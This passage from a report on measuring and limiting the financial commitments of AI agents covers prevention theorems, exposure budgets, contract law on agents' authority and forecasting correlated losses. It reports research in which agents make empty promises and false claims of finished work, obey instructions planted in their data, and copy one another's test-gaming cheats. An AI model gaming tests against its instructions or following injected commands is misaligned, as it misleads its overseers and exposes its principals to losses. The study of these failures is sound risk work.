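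| Economic scenarios | Attack scenarios, weighted by their cost to the attacker | In a changed form |
| Diversification | Running many agents | No, if they share a model |
| A model produces an estimate | An agent takes an action | No |
| Capital, each dollar of which offsets a dollar of loss | Safeguards | No |

The concepts that transfer best mostly concern who is responsible for a system and who may overrule them. A company could adopt the register of agents immediately. It would rank an agent that makes irrevocable payments with little review above one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model, and reassess both whenever the vendor updated that model.

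The measurements transfer less well to agents. A bank usually has time to question a credit model's number before lending, but an agent's mistake can take effect immediately. The last row of the table is the most important for limiting commitments, because if nothing can serve as capital, a company cannot let its agents take more risk by holding more capital against it.

### Why capital may have no equivalent

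Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons. One is that harms have no common unit. In a single session, an agent might leak a customer's record, send a payment to the wrong account and break a regulation. A company could assign a dollar value to each, but doing so would only hide its value judgments.

Safeguards also cannot replace one another the way dollars can. A bank can use the same capital to cover a bad mortgage or a trading loss, but a company cannot use its reviewers' spare time to restore a deleted database. The amount of harm that each extra unit of a safeguard removes also varies. In a simulation, each added unit of human review at first reduced the 99th percentile of financial loss by $4,056, but by only $589 once there was already a lot of review.

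The third reason is that some harm cannot be repaired. Nobody can recall data that a thief has copied, and some payments are final. The argument is convincing for data but much weaker for payments. If an agent sends $80,000 to the wrong account and the company cannot recover it, a reserve of $80,000 would still let the company pay its staff and suppliers. Bank capital likewise covers the loss on a failed loan without recovering the money. *Insuring Every Action* requires reserves for exactly the kind of action that software cannot undo by itself.

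An irreversible action is therefore not always an irreparable harm. A non-refundable ticket is irreversible, but its cost is a known sum of money.

### The prevention theorem

A reserve pays for a loss without making it smaller. Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem about a company that wants to limit the loss itself. The company sets a maximum for expected shortfall, here the average financial loss in the worst 1% of an agent's sessions. It can spend money on reviewing the agent's actions, on reversing harm, and on prevention, which makes some catastrophic actions impossible. Without prevention, however much it spends on the other two:

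expected shortfall ≥ smallest catastrophic loss × (chance of a catastrophe ÷ 1%)

This form holds when the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1% per session. If the right-hand side is above the company's limit, the company cannot meet that limit through review and reversal, however much it spends on them.

In the paper's example, a catastrophe is an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000, and it has a 0.59% chance of happening in each session under the worst attack considered. Catastrophes then make up 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, so the average loss in those sessions is at least $29,500, while the limit is $2,500. The simulated average was higher, at about $148,000, because most of the transfers were well above $50,000. To meet the limit at the lowest cost, the company had to make about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible.

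Nagaraj and Lee's proof is short because it relies mainly on the assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. They acknowledge that this depends on how a company has built its system and is "not a universal law". If reviewers stop a share q of catastrophic actions before they take effect, the minimum in the theorem and the simulated figure both shrink to (1 − q) times their original values.

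| Share of catastrophic actions that review stops | Theorem's minimum | Simulated expected shortfall from catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $29,700 | $148,000 |
| 90% | $2,970 | $14,800 |
| 99% | $297 | $1,480 |

Review before the action can therefore meet the $2,500 limit, but only if it stops more than 98% of these transfers, a demanding standard for people who have to check thousands of requests. In another of the paper's simulations, even the most thorough review let a catastrophic action through in about 0.066% of sessions, which would mean about 660 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year.

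### Stopping a commitment before it binds

Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for software that monitors agents while they work. They model a catastrophe as an instantaneous event that happens at a fixed average rate:

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

If the rate is one per decade, the chance is about 9.5% a year, however many monitors the company installs. This follows from the assumptions that monitors cannot change the rate and have no time to react.

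A company can often create that time. For example, it could hold every email that accepts a contract for an hour before sending it, which would let it stop a bad acceptance if its checks finish within the hour. Nagaraj and Lee accept that settlement delays, confirmation steps and staged commitments can work. They classify these measures as prevention because the measures change what the agent can do. They also classify hard limits on trades as prevention, since an order above the limit never reaches the market.

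This definition brings their position closer to the case for budgets, because the exposure budget designed by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also blocks an action before it takes effect. The theorem counts against controls that act only after losses appear, such as the circuit breaker they tested. The main difference between a budget and a ban is that a budget works only if the amount deducted for each action is about right. A rule against signing any contract above $10,000 needs no such estimate.

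A ban has a further advantage when someone is attacking the agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, removing half of an agent's catastrophic powers halves the chance that an attack of a given strength succeeds. It also halves attackers' effort, because they have less to gain, so the risk falls by three quarters. Better detection may push attackers towards harms that the monitors cannot detect. It also has to keep improving as attackers get better, while a ban does not.

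### What budgets can still handle

The lack of a common unit is a reason to have several budgets. Nagaraj and Lee set separate limits for financial loss, data exposure and breaches of regulations. They suggest that the finance, security and compliance departments each own one budget, and that only a senior risk committee may trade one against another. Sending a customer list to a supplier might then exceed the data budget without using any of the financial budget.

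A budget can also account for rare catastrophes if it uses expected shortfall instead of value-at-risk, which can miss them. In the paper's simulation, review and reversal brought the 99th percentile below $2,500 but never brought the expected shortfall below that amount. However, the charge is only as accurate as the company's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. For an action that could cost $50,000, the charge would be $29,500 if the company put the chance at 0.59%, but only $2,500 if it put the chance at 0.05%.

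The strongest reply is that most commercial obligations are debts of money, and companies can often pay to get out of them. Recent work on agents treats reversibility as a matter of degree. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those for which no compensation exists. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts actions into five classes by what the person or agent in charge could restore or compensate for, and by default its software asks for approval before actions in three of them. One of its examples is a public message, which an agent can delete but readers may remember.

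*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent can recover within an acceptable budget, whichever of the possible outcomes occurs. An action that passes needs less caution, and the agent can ask a person before taking one that fails. A company could apply this test to contracts. Suppose the purchasing agent's supply contract let the company leave at any time for $600. If the component's price doubled, the company could pay the $600 and for any delivery already due, instead of an extra $2,400 over six months. The right to leave has to be in the contract from the start, because a supplier profiting from the higher price has little reason to grant it later.

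### Which powers to remove

The argument for removing powers is strongest where money cannot repair the harm. An agent that negotiates with suppliers rarely needs the power to publish customer records or delete the only copy of the accounts. If it does need to do one of these things, the company can send the request through a separate system that requires a person's authorisation.

Removing the agent's power also makes sense for financial commitments that could cost more than the company can pay. For example, an unlimited guarantee creates only a financial obligation, but no reserve is certain to cover it. The agent can still negotiate the terms and draft the contract for a person to sign.

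A company can remove part of an agent's power by limiting the size of commitments that have a known maximum. The theorem's formula gives a rough guide. Suppose an agent signs one contract per session, with a 0.1% chance that the contract is worthless, and the company will accept an expected shortfall of $2,500. The largest contract the company should let the agent sign alone is then $25,000, because $25,000 × (0.1% ÷ 1%) = $2,500. This only limits the risk from each session, so the company still needs a budget for the total across sessions.

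Most of the purchasing agent's commitments belong in such a budget, because the subscription, the refund offer and the sub-agent's spending each have a known maximum. But the company should probably forbid the sub-agent from signing contracts of its own, since those would outlast its authority.

The supply contract is the exception, because its price has no cap. The company can still let the agent buy components in advance and remove only its power to sign contracts without a price cap. To enforce that rule, the software has to find the price clause and check it for a cap before the agent accepts.

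## Whether a system can recognise an obligation when it arises

All the stricter approaches depend on recognising obligations, and finding a missing price cap is only a small part of that. A ledger, an exposure budget or a reserve can cover a supply contract only if the software detects that the agent has agreed to one, and can count the right amount only if the software identifies the type of contract. A limit on payments avoids the problem because every payment goes through a checkout or a bank. But an agent can accept a supplier's terms in an ordinary email, so even a ban on signing contracts requires monitoring the agent's messages.

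### When an agent's words bind its principal

When a person negotiates for a company, the company is usually bound only if that person had authority. Authority is actual if the company granted it, for example by telling an employee to order components. It is apparent if the company's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the person has it. Suppose a company gives someone the title of purchasing manager but privately tells her to sign nothing above $500. If a supplier accepts her $2,400 order without knowing about the limit, the company generally has to pay, though it can discipline her.

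Software is not a legal person, so lawmakers usually treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. The main US state law on this is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under the Act, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. Its drafters reasoned that the intention needed for a contract comes from people programming and using the machine.

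Under the Act, someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering through a company's software can cancel the order if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. They must act promptly, return anything they received and not have benefited from it. A company has no matching right when its own software makes the mistake, and generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, and they left courts to adapt the rules if programs began to act autonomously.

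The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), has published a model law on automated contracting, adopted in 2024, which countries can copy into their own legislation. It attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the two sides have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not enough to avoid this. However, an optional article stops the other side from relying on an action if both of these conditions hold:

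- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The customer who ordered a Cybertruck for $1 from the vending agent would probably lose under this article, because anyone would realise that the machine's owner had not expected to sell one at that price. But a supplier that receives a normal order for 200 components a month has no reason to suspect anything, even if the agent's internal limit should have blocked the order.

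A contract may bind the company even if it exceeds an internal limit that the other side did not know about. If the software detects a commitment only after the agent has emailed it, the company can record the commitment but may be unable to refuse it. The company should record it even though the agent had no permission to make it, because otherwise the ledger will show money the company already owes as available.

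A company can protect itself better by announcing the limit. It could tell its suppliers that no order is valid without a numbered purchase order, and let only a separate system issue the numbers. The software would then have to check one channel instead of interpreting every email. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

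### Two chatbots in court

Such notices are less reliable with the public. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused to pay it.

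In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including the chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

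The Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, so the decision does not establish that a chatbot can make a contract. The finding meant that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to ensure a statement was accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. This kind of obligation would be harder for software to detect than a promise. The chatbot misstated a policy, so a program would have to compare its answer with the real policy to find the error. The amount was also unknown when the chatbot replied, because the loss arose only when Moffatt bought the tickets. Any other customer who relied on the same answer could have had a similar claim.

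A Chinese court reached the opposite result about a much clearer promise. Sixth Tone reports that in June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he objected, the system offered him 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, according to City News Service. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, ruling that an AI system cannot express a legally binding intention and that the developer had not authorised it to speak for the company. Neither side appealed, and the law firm Gowling WLG describes the judgment as final.

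The chatbots in the two cases had different jobs, as well as being in different countries and facing different legal claims. Liang's answered general questions, and nothing suggested that its developer used it to settle claims. Air Canada had put its chatbot where customers went for information about fares. A purchasing agent's job is even further from that of Liang's chatbot, because its company has told it to deal with suppliers. Software therefore needs information about an agent's role, as well as the text of a message, to judge whether the message creates an obligation.

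A system cannot recognise a legal obligation from its technical permissions alone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. Responsibility may also extend to the software's supplier. The paper cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

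### How well software detects promises

*Empty Commitments* measures how well a program can find promises in an agent's replies, although it was designed for a narrower problem. It defines an empty commitment as a promise to do something after the current turn that nothing in the agent's set-up can carry out. The agent may have no tool for the job or may not be running when the time comes. It may also promise that someone else will act ("A colleague will call you back") when it has no way to ask them.

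A promise that is empty in this sense can still cost the principal money. If an agent with no refund tool promises a refund, the customer may still be able to enforce the promise.

The study's checker works in three stages:

1. A language model lists every promise of later action in the reply, without knowing which abilities the agent has.
2. Fixed rules decide whether the agent's set-up could fulfil each promise. If fulfilling it requires a tool, they check whether the agent used that tool in the same turn.
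3. The language model answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it claims to have done something that never happened. Ordinary code then assigns a label.

The researchers tested four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on 293 requests for things like reminders, callbacks and summaries to be sent the next day. They counted a reply as a failure if it contained an empty promise, a false claim of completed work, or a promise that needed a tool the agent had not used.

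| Set-up | Failures, four smaller models | Failures, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, and no information about the agent's limits | 45.9% | 4.4% |
| No tools, but the prompt states the limits | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Scheduling tool, and no information about limits | 14.8% | 3% |

The failure rates depend heavily on the requests. With no tools or information about limits, the smaller models failed on 51.7% of the requests the researchers wrote from templates, but on only 12.0% of those from a collection of customer-support messages. GPT-6.1 Sol's figures need some caution because the model judged its own replies as part of the checker.

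For a company that keeps a ledger, the checker's accuracy matters more than these rates. The researchers compared it with 400 human labels. When the first stage found a promise in a reply, the human labellers agreed 94% of the time, but it found only 69% of the replies in which they saw one. The researchers consider these misses tolerable because they can only lower the study's reported failure rates. In a ledger, misses would be more expensive than false detections, because the company would owe money that the ledger did not show.

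The checker's definition of a commitment would also not suit a purchasing agent. The researchers ran its first stage on 300 lines of everyday dialogue, half of which another data set labels as commitments, and it flagged only 20% of that half. They had expected this, because the other data set counts accepting and declining offers as commitments, while theirs counts only promises of later action. But a purchasing agent often binds its company by accepting an offer. A company would need to build a checker for such messages and measure its accuracy again.

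Timing is easier to get right. In another experiment, the checker examined each reply before the user saw it, and the agent's model rewrote any reply that failed. With no tools, this cut the smaller models' failure rate by 42.5 percentage points, to about 3%. A company could use the same method to stop a promise before it becomes binding. The true rate may be higher than 3%, however, because the same checker graded the rewritten replies and could have missed the same promises both times.

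### When a promise ends

The software also has to recognise when an obligation is over. If it deletes one from its records too early, the agent can spend money that the company still owes. Payment or delivery usually ends an obligation, but sometimes a person waives it just by saying so.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, explain that an agent can be released from a promise only by the creditor (the person to whom it made the promise) or by someone whom the creditor or the operator's policy authorises. A more senior colleague does not have that power merely because of rank.

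One study tested six models in 1,440 scripted episodes of workplace chat. In each one, an agent promised a colleague to do something once a condition was met, such as booking a room when the agenda was final. In most episodes, someone then tried to cancel. Without a policy on who could cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after a different colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake. After the colleague who had received the promise cancelled it, the model acknowledged the message but still carried out the promise in 69% of runs.

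A one-paragraph policy made the larger models ask the creditor instead of dropping the promise, but it did little for the smaller models that carried out cancelled promises. Keeping a list of commitments stopped four of the five models tested with it from doing this. With both the list and the policy, GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone.

These promises were small favours between colleagues, but the principle also applies to contracts. If a manager tells the purchasing agent to forget about the components, the agent should stop making new orders but keep the $2,400 on the ledger, because the supplier has not released the company from the existing contract. If a colleague reports that the supplier has agreed to cancel, the agent should check with the supplier. GPT-6.1 Sol checked second-hand reports with the creditor in 44% of runs without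 the policy and in all runs with it.

The payment and hotel-booking protocols described earlier are stricter, since they release uncertain amounts only after receiving reliable evidence from the other side. That works for a hotel that can sign a statement, but a customer who never claims a refund will not sign anything, so the company has to close that entry when the offer expires.

### Choosing the right class

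Even if the software detects every commitment, it can misclassify one. If it records the purchasing agent's 12-month subscription as one the company can cancel monthly, the ledger will show $90 instead of $1,080, although the first payment is the same in both cases.

*Insuring Every Action* sorts actions into seven classes using a fixed series of tests. The software starts at the top of this table and stops at the first description that fits.

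| Test | Class | What happens if the action does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind someone outside the system's control? | External commitment | A person takes over |
| Does it move money above a fixed cap? | High-value payment | The software drafts it for approval |
| Does it move money up to the cap? | Low-value payment | Approved in advance |
| Does it overwrite or delete data irreversibly? | Destructive change | The software logs the proposal |
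| Does it overwrite or delete data reversibly? | Modification | The software records what would change |
| Does it only add data? | Addition | Approved in advance |
| Does it change nothing? | Reading | Approved in advance |

External commitments come first because Chen considers them the hardest to insure. A wire transfer that also binds a supplier is classed as an external commitment, not a payment. Chen argues that "unilateral reversal of a third-party obligation cannot be priced at any budget". A company indeed cannot pay to be released from a promise if the other side refuses, but the claim is too strong for ordinary contracts, which a company can often pay to leave. Even without an agreed fee, a company that breaks a contract usually owes damages, which courts calculate in money.

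Like Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's registry, the software relies on the tool's technical description and ignores what the agent writes about its own action. The drawback, as with the blast-radius scores, is that every email to a customer counts as an external commitment, whatever it says. A company that had a person approve every email would lose much of the benefit of having an agent, but if it relabelled email as harmless, it would miss the emails that offer refunds.

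The boundaries between classes are not always clear either. In its examples from customer-service tests, *Insuring Every Action* classes booking a flight as a high-value payment and booking a reservation as an external commitment. Both would leave a customer with a booking that the company has to honour. The paper classes coupons and store credit as low-value payments, although the company pays nothing until a customer uses them.

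When a proposal could mean several things, the software lists up to five plausible actions and reserves enough for the most expensive. If an agent's garbled request could mean either a $50 coupon or a $500 refund, the software reserves enough for the refund. This is sensible when the software is uncertain, but it does not help when the software assigns the wrong class with high confidence.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated that kind of mistake with colluding agents whose final transfers were wrongly labelled "refundable" and so charged less against the exposure budget. The budget let through about $1 million, compared with $459,000 when the labels were right. Losses exceeded the company's tolerance in 77% of runs. The ledger's total still looked acceptable because the charges it added up were too low.

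The registry reduces this risk because agents cannot choose the labels, and the system later checks each label against the receipt showing what happened. For a transfer, the receipt may arrive within days. If a 12-month contract is wrongly recorded as cancellable, the error may not show until the supplier refuses to let the company leave, and the agent could have signed many more contracts by then.

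### A test for missed obligations

None of these studies measures how often software misses a legally binding commitment. A convincing test would use real transcripts and contracts from agents at work. Lawyers would mark each point at which the principal became bound, and record the type of obligation, its maximum cost and what would end it. At least two lawyers should label each case separately, applying the law of a named country or state, because they may disagree about apparent authority. The test should also include many ordinary messages that create no obligation, because otherwise a checker could score perfectly by flagging every email.

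Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, offer a partial model for the contracts in a test set. Their agents negotiate catering supply contracts in plain English, and the researchers translate each contract into formal conditions to check whether the agents keep to it. The agents broke their contracts in 16% to 90% of episodes in which the other side was cooperating. A test set should therefore include breaches, because a company can owe damages when its agent fails to do something, even if there is no new message for a system to detect.

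The score should depend on money as well as on the number of commitments found:

share of value found = value of the obligations detected ÷ value of all the obligations

The purchasing agent's four commitments have a total face value of $5,890. Software that missed one of them would find 75% of the commitments, but the share of the value it found would depend on which one it missed.

| Commitment missed | Value missed | Share of value found |
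|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent's authority | $500 | 92% |
| Subscription | $990 | 83% |
| Refund offer | $2,000 | 66% |
| Supply contract | $2,400 | 59% |

Large commitments need a separate score, because one missed guarantee could cost more than thousands of missed refunds. They are rare, so the test set would have to be big. Software that found all 20 large commitments in a test could still miss up to about 14% of large commitments in general, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to find every one of about 300.

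A company whose software passed such a test could let its agent negotiate by email, while keeping some budget in reserve for obligations the software missed. If the software regularly missed supply contracts, the company would do better to let the agent make commitments only through purchase orders and other structured forms, and to make sure suppliers knew about this limit.

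## Whether agents' future exposure can be forecast and added up

Even software that finds every commitment has to put a figure on each one before an exposure budget can add them up. If the amount owed isn't fixed, that figure has to be a forecast. Banks have years of data for their forecasts and detailed rules about which risks can offset each other, but companies that use agents have little data and no such rules yet.

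### Why old data may not help

A bank that estimates its own conversion factors needs at least seven years of data on corporate borrowers. The data give it a basis for forecasting, though the forecast can still be wrong, as it was for the banks that dealt with Archegos. Nagaraj and Lee explain that past defaults are informative because, when many borrowers default at once, the cause is usually the economy, which doesn't adapt to a bank's controls. But when a company blocks one kind of malicious instruction, attackers try another, so last year's rate of successful attacks is a poor guide to next year's.

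The agents also change. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. They expect data on losses to go out of date in months, too.

If an agent signs ten contracts a week and its model changes after three months, the company has about 130 contracts to learn from. Even if none of them went wrong, the company could be 95% confident only that fewer than 2.3% of such contracts go wrong, which is far too imprecise for estimating the risk of rare disasters. That record would be consistent with a 0.05% or a 0.59% chance of catastrophe, but the charge for the $50,000 action discussed earlier was $2,500 at the lower probability and $29,500 at the higher one.

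Insurers of nuclear power stations once faced a similar shortage of claims data. According to Trout and colleagues, the insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, which later proved to be the right order of magnitude, while the estimate in a government report of the time was once in 20,000. The insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents in a similar way and use the scores in place of the missing claims data. This could work reasonably well for an agent's ordinary mistakes if insurers repeat the tests after every update, but it is less convincing for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

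Part of the forecast does not depend on the agent. Once the purchasing agent has signed its supply contract, the bill depends on the component's price, and the company can study years of past prices whichever model signed. The share of customers who claim refunds depends mostly on the product, although an agent could skew that share by making its offers mainly to dissatisfied customers. Only the sub-agent's spending depends directly on how an AI model will behave. The lack of data on agents is therefore a smaller problem for forecasting commitments already on the ledger than for predicting what agents will commit to next.

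### Incident records from 2026

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent failures and vulnerabilities disclosed since 2022. In 336 of them, an agent built on generative AI took the action in question, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm.

The 24% is the share of records that involved real harm, not the rate at which agents fail. Of the 336 records, 242 describe weaknesses found through responsible disclosure or research demonstrations, and only three of those involved real harm. If researchers published more demonstrations, the percentage would fall without agents becoming any safer. The same problem affects the comparison between fully autonomous agents and assistants, which might otherwise help in setting limits. Harm was real in 54% of the records about autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants, but disclosures and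 demonstrations make up only 26 of the 59 records on autonomous agents and 76 of the 83 on assistants.

To work out a rate, a company would need to know how many agents were running and how much they did, but nobody has those figures for the registry's records. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells agent-security products, also excluded the size of financial losses from their analysis because too few sources reported it. The registry is more useful for deciding what to test. It includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of these did real harm, so a company that planned only for attacks would miss many harmful failures.

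Court cases and insurance claims don't fill the gap. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI have rarely appeared so far.

Trout and colleagues come closest to estimating an incident rate. Their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their usage index grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. The largest losses may be growing. Air Canada's chatbot cost it about 800 Canadian dollars, whereas a Minnesota solar company is suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature that allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. If failures are becoming rarer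 but more expensive, the average loss per unit of use could be rising or falling.

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found no completed insurance claims for agent failures, so they based the size of losses on scenarios. Their method scores each run from a log of what the agent did, giving most weight to actions that are hard to undo. On 5,000 recorded coding runs, the score ranked a dangerous run above a harmless one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also prove that the amount of data an insurer needs grows with the number of different things an agent can do. An insurer can therefore learn a price only for an agent with a defined role, meaning one type of task and limited permissions. This could include a purchasing agent that can place a few kinds of order, but not a general assistant with access to everything its owner can do.

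### When one attack makes everything worse

A company can estimate separate risks well and still be misled when it combines them. Nagaraj and Lee's formula multiplies the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. Multiplying their averages is correct only if the three vary independently, but an attack raises all of them, which is a form of wrong-way risk. The hijacked agent takes more harmful actions, the attacker hides the evidence so that the company recovers less, and the agent's unused permissions let the attacker reach more.

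Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions of 12 steps each, with an attack in 3% of them. They used these settings for financial losses:

| | Ordinary session | Attacked session |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a single step does harm | 0.4% | 18% |
| Chance of at least one harmful step in 12 | 4.7% | 91% |
| Share of the loss the company cannot recover | 15% | 75% |
| Reach, relative to an ordinary session | 1 | 2.5 |

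By the formula, an attacked session is about 240 times as harmful as an ordinary one. The simulation also included occasional irreversible transfers, typically of about $80,000.

Nagaraj and Lee calculated an expected loss of $838 a session when they multiplied the three averages, and $1,775 when they let the three quantities rise together. The difference was much larger for the worst sessions. The 99th percentile of the loss was $16,764, and the 99.9th was $373,084, which is 210 times the $1,775 expected loss. Attacks occurred in 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

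The parameters are illustrative, so the dollar figures don't describe any real agent. But the product of the averages will be too low whenever an attack raises all three factors. A budget that charges the 95th percentile of each loss could miss these attacks altogether, since they affect only 3% of sessions.

### Agents that share a model

A company with many agents may need less cover for each one, because their losses can average out. Nagaraj and Lee tested this with 256 agents, leaving out irreversible transfers. A single agent needed $2,245 to cover its losses at the 99th percentile. The figure fell to $153 per agent when the 256 agents were independent, but only to $782 when they shared a model, so that one attack could affect many of them.

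| How the company works out cover for 256 agents | Total |
|---|---|
| Assume that the agents fail independently | $39,000 |
| Simulate the shared model | $200,000 |
| Add up each agent's own 99th percentile | $575,000 |

In this simulation, simple addition is safe but ties up almost three times as much money as necessary, while assuming independence sets aside only a fifth of what the company needs. Nagaraj and Lee write that a group with a shared model gets essentially no benefit from diversification. Their figures show a little more benefit than that, since agents that always failed together would need the full $2,245 each.

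Xu and colleagues give a formula for the part of the risk that never averages out. Suppose that with probability q a fault in the shared model affects every agent, and that otherwise their losses are independent. As the number of agents grows, the standard deviation of the average loss per agent approaches:

√(q × (1 − q)) × (average loss in a model failure − average loss otherwise)

If q is 1% and the two averages are $5,000 and $50, this comes to about $490, compared with an expected loss of only about $100 per agent. Adding another thousand agents would barely reduce the $490.

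Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. A company can spread its agents across providers, and most developers of AI applications already keep a second provider as a backup. Using several providers helps with faults in a single model, but may not be enough if the agents respond to each other. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents on different models, with no fault in common, can still fail together if they defer to one another more when conditions are bad.

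### A shared trigger

In the main simulation of the exposure budget, a price alert made 50 agents buy at once, but the company still recovered 75% of the money on average. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a harsher version in which the trigger cut average recovery to 25%, as could happen if all the agents rushed to buy from a supplier that was about to fail. Losses exceeded the company's tolerance in 59% of these runs, even though the ledger total stayed within the budget.

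The charges were too low for the new conditions. The ledger charged 52 cents for each dollar of purchases, but the company was now losing an average of 75 cents on each dollar. At the 52-cent rate, a budget of $250,000 allows about $480,000 of purchases, which would lose $360,000 if the agents made them all during the burst. Ordinary purchases had usually used up some of the budget before the burst, which is probably why the other 41% of runs stayed within tolerance.

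Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then let the system raise its charges once it detected the trigger. This worked only if detection was almost instant. With a delay of five steps in a burst of 50, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector. In ten steps the agents propose about 25 purchases. At the median price, the charges for those total about $195,000, which uses up most of the budget before the higher charge applies.

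All this assumes that agents react alike. To check, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service, and AgentDojo tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in their data. They sorted the agents' effects on the outside world into six types, such as paying, refunding, deleting and sending. In AgentDojo, 35 planted instructions each appeared in at least 20 runs, where the agents were working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same instruction produced the same type of effect, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

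This is good evidence that a common cause can make many agents act alike, but weaker evidence about how much money they would lose together, because the six types are broad. Two agents that both send an email count as agreeing, even if the emails have different contents.

### Behaviour that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could fail the test honestly or report it, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34%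 of the agents that saw one still cheated.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and showed every agent the work of six neighbours. The cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the other agents.

A company that tested this model alone would therefore get a figure that was wrong by a factor of 13 once the agents could see an accepted cheat. Something similar might happen if one purchasing agent's excessive refund went through and other agents could read about it in a shared log. However, Vaid tested only programming problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Warnings from honest agents also held cheating in the networks to 12% instead of 30%, and all 3,055 agents followed the rules when the networks moved on to a second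 problem.

Where behaviour does spread, the resulting harm is hard to forecast. Nagaraj and Lee use a branching ratio, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. Below 1 the outbreak dies out, and above 1 it can reach a large part of the group. An outbreak affects five agents on average at a ratio of 0.8 and ten at 0.9, so a small error in the ratio can double the forecast. Under conditions that Nagaraj and Lee set out, the ratios for different routes can be added together. If a compromised agent infects an average of 0.6 others through shared tools and persuades another 0.6 through its messages, the combined ratio is 1.2, and a company that examined only one route would wrongly conclude that outbreaks die out.

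### The purchasing agent under stress

The $5,030 estimate for the purchasing agent assumed that customers would claim 30% of the refunds and that the sub-agent would use 40% of its authority. A shortage of the component could make both percentages too low. Its price could rise, and the company might use a substitute that breaks, leading customers to claim refunds and the sub-agent to spend its whole allowance on emergency deliveries.

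| Commitment | Earlier estimate | Under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $990 | $990 |
| Supply contract, at high prices | $3,240 | $3,240 |
| Refund offer | $600 (30% claimed) | $1,800 (90% claimed) |
| Sub-agent's authority | $200 (40% used) | $500 (all used) |
| **Total** | **$5,030** | **$6,530** |

The total rises by 30% and exceeds the commitments' face value of $5,890, which is based on components staying at $2. A severe shortage could push the price beyond its 95th percentile. If components cost $4 throughout, the total would be $8,090.

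### Add-ons, caps and shorter authority

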